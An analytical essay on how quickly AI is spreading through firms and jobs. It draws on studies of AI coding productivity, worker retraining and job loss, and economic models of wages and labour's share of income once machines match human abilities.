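Adoption figures depend heavily on which firms a survey reaches and what it counts as adoption. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put adoption by organisations at 88 per cent in 2025. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, found that only 20 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI that year, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. Business surveys like the one behind the higher figure tend to reach larger companies, and they count a company as an adopter even if only one department uses AI. Eurostat's sample is a better guide to the typical employer, though it covers only Europe. Even on Eurostat's measure, adoption rose by almost half in one year.

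About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, according to Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference. Even at the upper figure, saving a third of the time in those hours would have saved little more than 1 per cent of all working time. Use has grown since, and more than a billion people worldwide now use AI.

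ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and took about another year to reach 200 million. People who think that AI is spreading at record speed often cite the first milestone. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

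A fairer comparison measures what share of people use each technology a given number of years after its first mass-market product appeared. Bick, Blandin and Deming did this with American household surveys in 2024. They found that generative AI had spread faster overall than the personal computer or the internet, but at work it had spread about as fast as the personal computer. This is the best like-for-like measure available, and it partly supports both the view that AI is spreading unusually quickly and the view that its pace has a precedent.

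AI appears to have spread faster than electricity did. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, AI assisted with up to 3.5 per cent of working hours, while electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of factory power almost 20 years after the first generating stations. Neither figure measures how far firms had rearranged their work, the stage that matters most for jobs, and AI's lead may be smaller there.

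### What programmers did with faster coding

Software is the best place to look for that rearrangement, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. The share of new American code written with AI rose from 5 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in early 2025, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. But AI had raised productivity by only 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which covers the same research, reports that the whole gain came from experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

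Later tools did much more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take on a whole task alone. So many developers now use AI privately that it is hard to find a comparison group of non-users in the same month, so they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier.

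The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a release is a finished version for people to use.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
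| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, because people still have to review changes and decide what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.25, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that if half of a production process became free and unlimited, output would rise by only 26 per cent.

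Better tools have raised the number of software releases, but the gap between growth in commits and growth in releases has not shrunk. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, so releases grew by just over a quarter as much as commits. With all three tools, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, only a sixth as much.

Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find the good ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also exclude software that companies write for themselves, and a count of releases would miss any improvement in the apps themselves.

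Inside a company, managers can push work through the later steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

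Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself made little difference. Developers gained about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and those who had used it more gained more. He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month and attribute a 46 per cent increase to AI, but regard the exact size as uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The extra pull requests were substantive, since they were larger than before and more of them fixed faults or added features.

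The age of the code mattered, as the age of factories had. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. Newer projects also use more modern programming tools, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

Code review soon became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the firm moved much of the reviewing to AI. People went from reviewing 89 per cent of pull requests to 68 per cent, while AI went from about 19 to 84 per cent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The firm did not have to undo changes more often than before, which suggests the new arrangement worked, although some faults take longer than a few months to show.

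One organisation may therefore choose to shorten a step that limits output in another. The firm could do this because its managers controlled the whole process and could reverse a faulty change. A hospital that stopped checking scans would have neither advantage. The doubling of pull requests per developer at the firm also did not depend on cutting programmers. Total pull requests tripled, so about 50% more people must have been contributing code, perhaps including some managers who had written little before.

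The firm's spending on its main AI coding tool also rose quickly, from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is still small beside a programmer's pay, but another twentyfold increase would bring it to about $17,000 a month. Even if tokens get cheaper, cost will still limit adoption if firms' token use grows faster than prices fall.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

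An AI company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model on the day it is ready, whereas factories had to wait for wiring before they could use electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but argue that deployment was only one of many delays and that removing it "probably made diffusion slightly faster". One of their own examples suggests that it can matter more. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically when a question needed it, and use rose dramatically.

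Progress in capability can also shorten the later stages. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90 per cent in little over a year, and it rose fastest after a stronger model was released in November 2025. The researchers could not show that AI users gained more than other developers after any model release, but by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a reliable comparison.

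AI can also do part of its own installation, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and at this firm it took over much of the checking that its output required. Many places still need specialists, and OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, but their work is largely programming, which AI could speed up.

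Employers are also pressing staff to adopt AI. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not take up AI tools. Where employers hesitate, new firms without old buildings or habits could take their customers. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, expects no delay in adoption and reports that the best start-ups are reaching $100 million in revenue faster than ever. Sequoia invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in saying this, and the rapid growth of firms selling AI does not show that their customers have reorganised.

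Slow firms have been replaced only slowly in recent decades. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from EIG, a research group concerned with economic dynamism, reports that fewer new firms have been starting up in America and that lagging firms have fallen further behind the leaders. It also discusses work by Fort and colleagues that disputes the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. They conclude that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and turn them into growth about as well, but that some trend common to all firms holds growth down. One possible explanation, which Fort and colleagues did not test, is that ideas now spread more slowly from the best firms to the rest. If so, AI could remain concentrated for years in the firms that use it best. AI could also help reverse the trend, since a start-up can now use software to do much of what once took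 a large staff.

### Whether adoption must take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework while becoming more open about how much AI might do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They think some delays are not worth keeping. They see resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an obstacle to progress, and slow drug trials as a reason to look for faster ways of testing.

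Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that the framework is right unless some break with the past occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He also expects future jobs to be radically different. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he predicts that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely, leaving people the unspecified work in between, including deciding what to do next. The displacement of tasks he forecasts is very large but gradual, and an abstract for his Stanford seminar in May, posted on SUpost (2026), still gives the timescale as decades.

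It is hard to dispute that several steps separate capability from effects on society, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call this claim almost tautological. The much stronger claim that those steps take decades doesn't follow from this and rests mainly on the history of earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI turns out to be unlike those technologies in the long run.

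The evidence from 2026 suggests that adoption times vary too much between occupations for one figure to be useful. A determined company needed about ten months to double its measured output in digital work where mistakes were easy to undo and it controlled every step. Ten years may bring little change where a regulator must approve the machine or a professional must answer for its errors, as the growing number of radiologists shows. Someone starting a four-year course can count on slow adoption for protection only in the second kind of work.

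## How fast workers can move to new work

The outpacing argument assumes a limit on how fast people can retrain, but retraining can mean several things that take very different amounts of time. A person can learn a new computer program in a week and nursing in a few years. Someone who has lost a job may need much longer to find another that pays as well, and may never find one, however fast they learn. A workforce can also change without anyone retraining, as young people enter growing occupations and older people retire from shrinking ones, but this takes decades.

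### Why the computer boom passed older workers by

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared the American labour market in the 40 years after 1900, when factories took up electricity and assembly lines, with the 40 years after 1980, when businesses took up information technology (IT). Using census records of men aged 16 to 64, they scored each occupation by how many of its workers were in industries that used the new technology heavily. Machinists and toolmakers scored high in the earlier period, and scientists, instructors and managers in the later one. They then measured how much faster the high-scoring occupations grew.

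| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | IT, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| When employment in exposed occupations pulled ahead | By 1920 | Only after 2000 |
| Relative pay | Changed little | Rose fast by 1990, then slowly fell back |
| Extra job growth over the whole period in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed | About 21% | About 13% |
| How much more workers under 30 responded than workers of 30 and over | 21% | 124% |

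The article's text gives the extra job growth as 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, but its regressions use logarithms, so their coefficients work out to about 21 and 13 per cent.

Workers aged 30 and over moved into factory occupations almost as readily as younger workers did. But the older workers hardly moved into IT-heavy occupations, and their response over 40 years is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

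Adão and colleagues attribute much of the difference to skill specificity, meaning how much the new work differed from the old. They described each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. The occupations that gained from new technology had much the same mix as the rest of the economy in 1900, but an unusual one in 1980. Few existing workers could do the 1980 jobs, so employers bid up the pay of those who could. Higher pay attracted young people who were still choosing what to learn, but they arrived only as fast as each new generation started work. Slow growth in demand would not explain this pattern, because pay rose at least a decade before employment did.

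Adão and colleagues could reproduce the IT period in a model only by assuming that people already at work could not switch to new work at all. Under that assumption, people in the workforce when the technology arrived could expect to see about half of the eventual adjustment in their lifetimes.

This is good evidence that the speed of adjustment depends on the kind of work as well as the people. But the study leaves out women and assumes that occupations ranked similarly by task mix in 1900 and 1980, and Adão and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the difference skill specificity explains. It also tracks who entered growing occupations, not what happened to people who lost work, so it doesn't show whether a typist who never became a programmer found a good job elsewhere.

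If people work for about 36 years, as the model assumes, an occupation that stops hiring loses about 2.8 per cent of its workers a year to retirement, and half of them in 25 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 2 per cent of people's remaining tasks each year since 1950, so retirement could have absorbed much of the displacement if automation was spread evenly. But if an occupation needed only half its workers within five years, about 13 per cent would retire and another 37 per cent would have to move elsewhere.

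*Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025) suggests that adjustment to AI could be faster than adjustment to IT, because people can use language models with the skills they already have. This reasoning applies to jobs that use AI. A clerk whose job disappears may have to move to work that AI can't do, such as wiring buildings or caring for patients, which is very different from clerical work.

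### What the race between education and technology measures

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a race between education and technology in the 1970s, and Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, economists at Harvard, later used the phrase as the title of a book. It sounds like the outpacing argument but concerns pay. New technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, schools and colleges raise the supply, and the pay gap between more and less educated workers shows which has grown faster:

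growth of the pay gap ≈ (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply) / σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers. Adão and colleagues cite Goldin and Katz's estimates of 5 in the early twentieth century, when a high-school diploma separated the groups, and 1.6 in the late twentieth century, when a college degree did. If demand ran 10 per cent ahead of supply, the pay gap would widen by about 2 per cent in the first case and 6 per cent in the second.

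Education can lag behind technology for decades even while almost everyone has a job. The usual remedy is more schooling, which depends on technology making educated people more valuable. But studies of which jobs AI could affect consistently find the highest exposure in well-paid occupations that require a degree or other training after school, so more education may no longer protect workers from displacement.

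### What losing a job costs

Economists often study the effects of job loss by following people who were laid off in a plant closure or mass layoff, since these events have little to do with how well any one person worked. Manning and Aguirre review this research in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) and find that earnings losses can last more than a decade. In one study they cite, young men who lost their jobs earned 18.3 per cent less at first and still earned 9.1 per cent less five years later. Other research finds lasting losses of 10 to 18 per cent for older workers. Americans aged 55 to 64 who lose a job are also 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.

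The kind of job people move to makes a large difference to their earnings. Those who moved to more skilled work caught up with what they would otherwise have earned within seven years, while those who moved to less skilled work never did. People who can choose more skilled work probably had better prospects anyway, so the move may not explain the whole gap. More transferable skills help modestly. A 10-point increase in transferability goes with losses 1 to 4 per cent smaller.

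Manning and Aguirre combined savings, age, transferable skills and the local density of jobs into an index of how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. In the published version, they count 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. About 23.9 million of them work in occupations that score above the median for coping, and 3.3 million work in occupations that score low, mostly clerical and support work. The low-scoring group was 6.1 million in the January draft, so the count depends heavily on method.

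The index gives some reason to think that a lawyer or manager who loses a job while most others keep theirs will cope. It is weaker evidence that a whole profession would cope with losing work at once, because savings run out and the jobs to which those skills transfer most easily are often jobs that AI can do too.

### Whether retraining works

The main American retraining programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched the trainees in about 108,000 spells of training with similar people who received only help with their job search. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI later earned about $1,470 a quarter (14 per cent) more than their matches. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less.

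In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports much less encouraging results from some 23 million completed spells in the same programme. It found that 27 per cent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry, and few moved to work that was harder to automate. But only about 5 per cent of participants received any training, so these figures mostly describe outcomes for people who got help with a job search.

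The more serious challenge is that earlier randomised trials of American programmes found no statistically significant gains in jobs or earnings, according to Jacobs and Canedy's summary. Random assignment is better evidence than matching, because caseworkers decide who gets WIOA training and may choose people who would have done well anyway. Hyman and colleagues also followed earnings for only three quarters after training. Still, their trainees had earned about as much before training as the workers they were matched with. The gains came mainly in years when employers were short of workers, so training may well help in a tight labour market and do little in a slack one. If so, it would help least after AI had put many people out of work.

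### When many people retrain at once

Training places, instructors and employers willing to take on beginners are also limited. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which machines eventually take over 35 per cent of work and only the speed varies. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in the slow case and 4.4 years in the fast case. The economy can move at most 2.6 per cent of the workforce from displacement into new jobs each year. Displacement peaks at 2.6 per cent a year in the slow case and almost 9 per cent in the fast case.

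A queue forms, and everyone in it waits longer. Some give up and leave the labour force for disability benefits or early retirement. The share of displaced workers who leave rises from 8 per cent in the slow case to 26 per cent in the fast one, although machines eventually do the same amount of work in both. With half the capacity, the share is 24 per cent in the slow case and 45 per cent in the fast one.

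Levy Yeyati calibrated the 8 per cent to a 2024 survey of displaced workers, in which the rate was about 4 per cent for those under 35 and 18 per cent for those over 54. The capacity figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many people an economy can retrain in a year. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the mechanism is plausible. It implies that the limit on workers' speed in the outpacing argument depends partly on the number of training places. WIOA supports training for around 200,000 people a year for about $500 million.

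### Workers need not keep up with machines

Displaced workers need only find tasks that someone will still pay them to do. A bookkeeper who becomes a care worker no longer competes with accounting software, so whether the software improves twofold or 256-fold doesn't affect the new job. What matters then is how fast workers can move, which may be a matter of months. In the training records that Levy Yeyati used, trainees finished and found work at a rate that implies an average of about nine and a half months when there is no queue.

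This objection defeats the simplest form of the outpacing argument, in which people lose because they learn more slowly than machines improve. The revised results of Hyman and colleagues also support the objection, because exposed workers gained mostly by moving away from AI. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recommends shorter moves that use what people already know. For example, a former paralegal could check contracts for clauses that an AI has invented. This move takes little training, but one checker may replace several paralegals, and the checking may be automated next.

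Finding a job quickly also does not mean finding a comparable one. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of people in the programme go into low-paid support roles such as nursing assistant, where employers need staff but careers rarely advance. Such a job is a poor substitute for someone who took out a mortgage on an accountant's salary, even if it takes only ten weeks to learn. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims of lasting unemployment than against claims of lasting income loss.

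### AI as a teacher

AI might also help people learn faster. The best test of this is whether they do better later without the AI, because someone can produce excellent work with a chatbot without learning anything.

In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, took a practice test for graduate school admission, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took another test unaided. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors achieved about the same improvement in the same hour. One of the AI tutors that matched them cost 7 cents a session, cheap enough for anyone to have one, compared with a typical $75 an hour for a person. The second test came straight after the lesson, so the trial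 didn't measure how much people remembered later.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Those who asked the AI to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write for them did not. But students chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not have caused this difference.

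Other trials found that using AI harmed people's learning or their later unaided work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and saved no significant time. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's work while they had it but made their unaided work worse afterwards, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. Wu, Belem and Fu similarly found, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone.

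These results conflict less than they seem to, because people tend to learn when AI explains and learn little when it does the work for them. Experience may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. That is discouraging for retraining, because people who retrain are beginners. But Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which adults with less education kept some of their gains.

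None of these trials shows that AI helps anyone qualify for a new occupation sooner. Most involved an hour or less of study, and they tested narrow skills. Much of vocational training is supervised practice, which AI can't easily shorten. If half of a two-year nursing course is classroom study and AI lets students finish that half twice as fast, the course still takes 18 months.

AI tutoring could do more to shorten the queue for training, because it needs few instructors. In Levy Yeyati's model, each additional person displaced at the peak of the slow transition costs other displaced workers a combined 1.29 years of average earnings, by making them wait longer or give up. Doubling the system's capacity cuts that cost to 0.31 years. AI tutors alone could not double capacity, because it is measured in the model by how many people find work, and employers would still have to hire them.

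### When the new job disappears too

An AI that can teach a subject well can often do much of the work that requires knowledge of that subject. AI tutoring may therefore be most useful to workers entering programming or accounting, where AI is also most likely to take over the work. Levy Yeyati's model omits this risk because it assumes that displaced workers move to a sector that the new technology does not automate.

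Suppose instead that every job disappears L years after a person begins training for it, and that the person then immediately starts training for another. If training takes T years, the person spends a share 1 − T/L of their time at work.

| Years until the job disappears | Time at work with four-year training | Time at work with one-year training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 80% | 95% |
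| 8 | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | None | 75% |

As jobs disappear faster, long courses become useless well before short ones do. With one-year courses, unemployment would reach the 70 per cent that Danaher had in mind only if every available job disappeared within about 17 months of someone starting to train for it. That condition is far more extreme than machines improving faster than people learn, and a single lasting occupation with enough vacancies would keep unemployment below that level.

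The calculation also understates how hard it is for workers to move, because it leaves out the time spent looking for a job, the cost of each course and any fall in pay. Many people would also stop retraining after the second or third attempt, particularly near retirement. Once people expect a job to disappear, fewer will train for it, so employers may run short of staff in occupations that machines have not yet taken over.

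Retraining programmes may be preparing people for the wrong jobs. Jacobs and Canedy count a move into less routine work as a success, because routine tasks were the easiest to automate until recently, but they point out that such a move can increase a person's exposure to AI. For example, a filing clerk who retrained as a data analyst in 2020 would have followed sensible advice but moved into a job with more of the tasks that language models do well.

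When nobody can be sure which jobs will last, a worker loses less by being paid while training. Jacobs and Canedy found the best outcomes among people in apprenticeships, though they may have been more employable to begin with. An employer who pays an apprentice also stands to lose money if the job disappears, so it has a reason to judge whether the job will last. Apprenticeships made up only 2 per cent of WIOA training in 2023–24.

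## Scarce computing power and the wages of people

Retraining helps only if there is other paid work to move into. Some economists argue that there would be, even if machines became better than people at everything, because computing power would be limited and its owners would save it for its most valuable uses. The wages for the remaining work are much less certain.

### Worse at everything and still employed

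Suppose a machine can either screen 50 chemical compounds as possible drugs or process 40 invoices in an hour. A person can either screen one compound or process 10 invoices in the same time. A company has one hour of machine time and one hour of a person's time, and it needs 10 invoices processed.

| Who processes the invoices | Compounds screened by the machine | Compounds screened by the person | Total |
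|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 37.5 | 1 | 38.5 |
| The person | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The machine is four times as fast at invoices, but the company does better by leaving them to the person. Processing ten invoices takes the machine as long as screening 12.5 compounds, but takes the person only as long as screening one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in invoices, meaning the person gives up less than the machine does by processing them. Someone who is worse than the machine at everything still has a comparative advantage in something, unless the machine is better at every task by exactly the same factor.

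If each compound is worth $4 to the company, a machine-hour is worth $200, and a person who frees a quarter of a machine-hour with each hour of work is worth up to $50 an hour. If machine time becomes so plentiful that an hour is worth only $4, the person should still process the invoices, but for at most $1 an hour. Comparative advantage determines who does which task, but the wage depends on the value of machine time.

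Noah Smith, an economics writer, makes the optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but keeps the secretary anyway, because an hour spent on deals is worth more than an hour of typing. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task, but he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the vast majority of people would still have well-paid jobs, many similar to those of 2024.

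This argument requires a limit on machines that does not also limit people. The venture capitalist has only so many hours in a day, but an AI system can run as a million copies at once, so something else has to limit its time. Smith suggests the supply of chips could do this. Owners would also have to keep finding valuable uses for machine time as the supply grew, or its price would fall and wages would fall too.

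Steve Newman replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024) that the typing example leaves out much of what makes people costly to employ. A slow typist wastes only his own time, but a less skilled driver can wreck a van and a less skilled surgeon can harm a patient. Explaining a job to a person may also take longer than an AI would take to do it. In the invoice example, if the machine spends 15 minutes explaining the work and checking the result, the person saves it no time and is worth nothing, however scarce chips are. This objection is strong for short tasks and for work where mistakes do serious damage, but weaker for long jobs that a person can finish without help.

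### The computing power that would replace a person

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the paper on which Thompson and colleagues commented, the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what machine time would be worth in the long run. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that computing power then grows without limit.

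Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so its price rises without limit if its quantity stays fixed while the economy expands. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without any increase in supplementary work, and the price of that work stays moderate. Supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, design and, he suggests, academic economics.

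Restrepo shows that machines would eventually do some of the work in every bottleneck task, although comparative advantage might seem to imply that some tasks would be left to people for good. The machines' output would keep growing with computing power, while the output of a fixed number of people would not. The tasks left to people would become scarcer relative to everything else, and their price would rise until it was profitable to use machines for them too, however inefficient the machines were. If the drug company needed a thousand times as many invoices and could hire no more people, it would have to use machines for invoices. Similarly, when a large country trades with a small one, the small country can specialise, but the large one has to make both goods, and its costs set the price.

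People can continue to do bottleneck work alongside the machines, but their hour is then worth only the computing power it saves:

wage = A × CEU

A is the extra output from one more unit of computing power. CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the computing power a machine would need to replace a person at whichever of their tasks is hardest for machines. In the invoice example, A is $200 and CEU is a quarter of a machine-hour, so A × CEU is $50. People in supplementary work earn less than A × CEU, since otherwise firms would automate their work, so moving into supplementary work doesn't lead to ever-rising pay.

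In this model, A does not fall to zero as computing power grows. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, doubling the computing power doubles the output of every essential task, and the extra units are as useful as the earlier ones. Wages therefore settle at some level above zero.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Suppose 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to their old methods. They would produce as much as they used to, but the rest of the economy would lose what they currently add, which in a competitive market equals their wages. The move could not raise total output, because the model assumes that the economy already uses labour efficiently. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

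This guarantee applies to total wages, not to each worker's pay, so a specialist's pay could fall while a labourer's rose. It is also relative to an economy with no computing power. Thompson and colleagues note that it is unclear whether workers would gain by going from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

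Even if wages hold up, labour's share of income tends to zero, because output grows with computing power and the value of human work does not. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, labour's share is at most

human computing power / (human + machine computing power)

Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The world's AI computing capacity in 2025 was about 10²² calculations a second, so 8 billion brains have roughly 8,000 to 800,000 times as much. If AI capacity tripled every year, as it did in 2025, machines would catch up in 8 to 12 years, and labour's share could then be at most half. If it grew by 32 per cent a year, the long-run rate of improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar, catching up would take 32 to 49 years. Machines would catch up sooner if their software needed less computation than a brain.

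Wages can rise while labour's share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Restrepo's extension to science also allows wages to rise. If AI does research, better technology makes each unit of computing power more productive, which raises the wage in the formula above, although labour's share still tends to zero.

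### If computing power stops growing or some tasks stay human

Restrepo's conclusions assume that computing power grows without bound, that machines can do every task with a finite amount of it, and that no other resource is scarce. If computing power stops growing or machines still can't do some essential task, workers keep a larger share of income than he predicts. If another resource is scarce, his guarantee about total wages may not hold.

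Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will keep growing. If chips and algorithms stop improving, more computing power will require a proportional increase in spending. At some point, automating the next task might cost more than paying a person, and investors would stop adding capacity. In Restrepo's model, labour could keep up to 20 per cent of income if machine capacity stopped at four times human capacity. Physical limits are unlikely to stop growth that early, since Restrepo cites a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴ calculations a second. Cost might stop it, but only if the recent fall in the price of machine work ends.

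Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions whether machines can do every task with a finite amount of computing power. In Bara's version of the model, physical work takes far more computing power than cognitive work. If machines can never do some essential physical work, labour can keep a constant share of income forever. If they can do all of it, but only with a very large amount of computing power, labour's share eventually falls to zero. In one example, physical work needs 10 million times as much computing power as cognitive work, and machines take over the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

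The theory is sound, but the 92-year estimate is unreliable. The example starts with 10²² calculations a year, while the figure it is based on is 10²² a second, about 30 million times as much. The example also includes only about half a million full-time workers. With the corrected starting figure and a billion workers, the wait is about 44 years if computing power grows 22 per cent a year, as Bara assumes, or about 8 years if it triples every year. The robots would still need to be built.

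Physical tasks also seem unlikely to need infinite computing power, since human brains manage all of them with a finite amount. Permanent protection from automation is more plausible where customers want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better artificial doctor. His reply is convincing about medicine but not about sport.

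Such jobs support wages in general only if people spend enough of their growing income on them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* concludes that labour's share of income will probably still approach zero, but takes no position on whether wages will rise. It also warns that most of what remains of that share might go to a few top entertainers.

### The case for wages below subsistence

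Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, drops the assumption that nothing else is scarce. He treats AGI as an enormous addition to the labour force and uses a standard production function:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

L is labour, including AI. K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land or any other resource that investment can't increase. A now stands for the level of technology, and the wage is what one more worker adds to output. The table shows how wages would change if technology stayed constant and the exponents were 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

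| What grows | Wage after 100-fold growth | Wage after million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 16% of the old wage | 0.4% |
| Labour and capital | 63% | 25% |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% | 100% |

Barnett worries that in the short run labour will grow faster than capital. The world's computing power doubles every few years, and each new chip could run more artificial workers, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. In the long run, capital could catch up with labour, but land and energy could not. He puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

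Better technology raises wages, and the table suggests that it could offset the fall. With labour and capital both up a million-fold, a fourfold improvement in technology would restore the old wage. Barnett agrees that innovation could keep wages up for many years but argues that it has to stop eventually. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that growth must end, but it is of little use for predicting the next 100 years, and Barnett thinks the limits are still far off. His long-run forecast would be stronger if land were harder to replace than the formula assumes, because land's share of income would then grow as it became scarcer.

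Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, objects that Barnett treats AI and people as perfect substitutes. That would require AI to be better than people by the same factor at every task. Engines came close to this with horses. They were about 100 times better at nearly everything horses did, and the number of horses collapsed. People with and without degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other, so Tabarrok thinks people and AI are even less likely to be. If they are not, more AI would make people more productive, because people and AI could each specialise.

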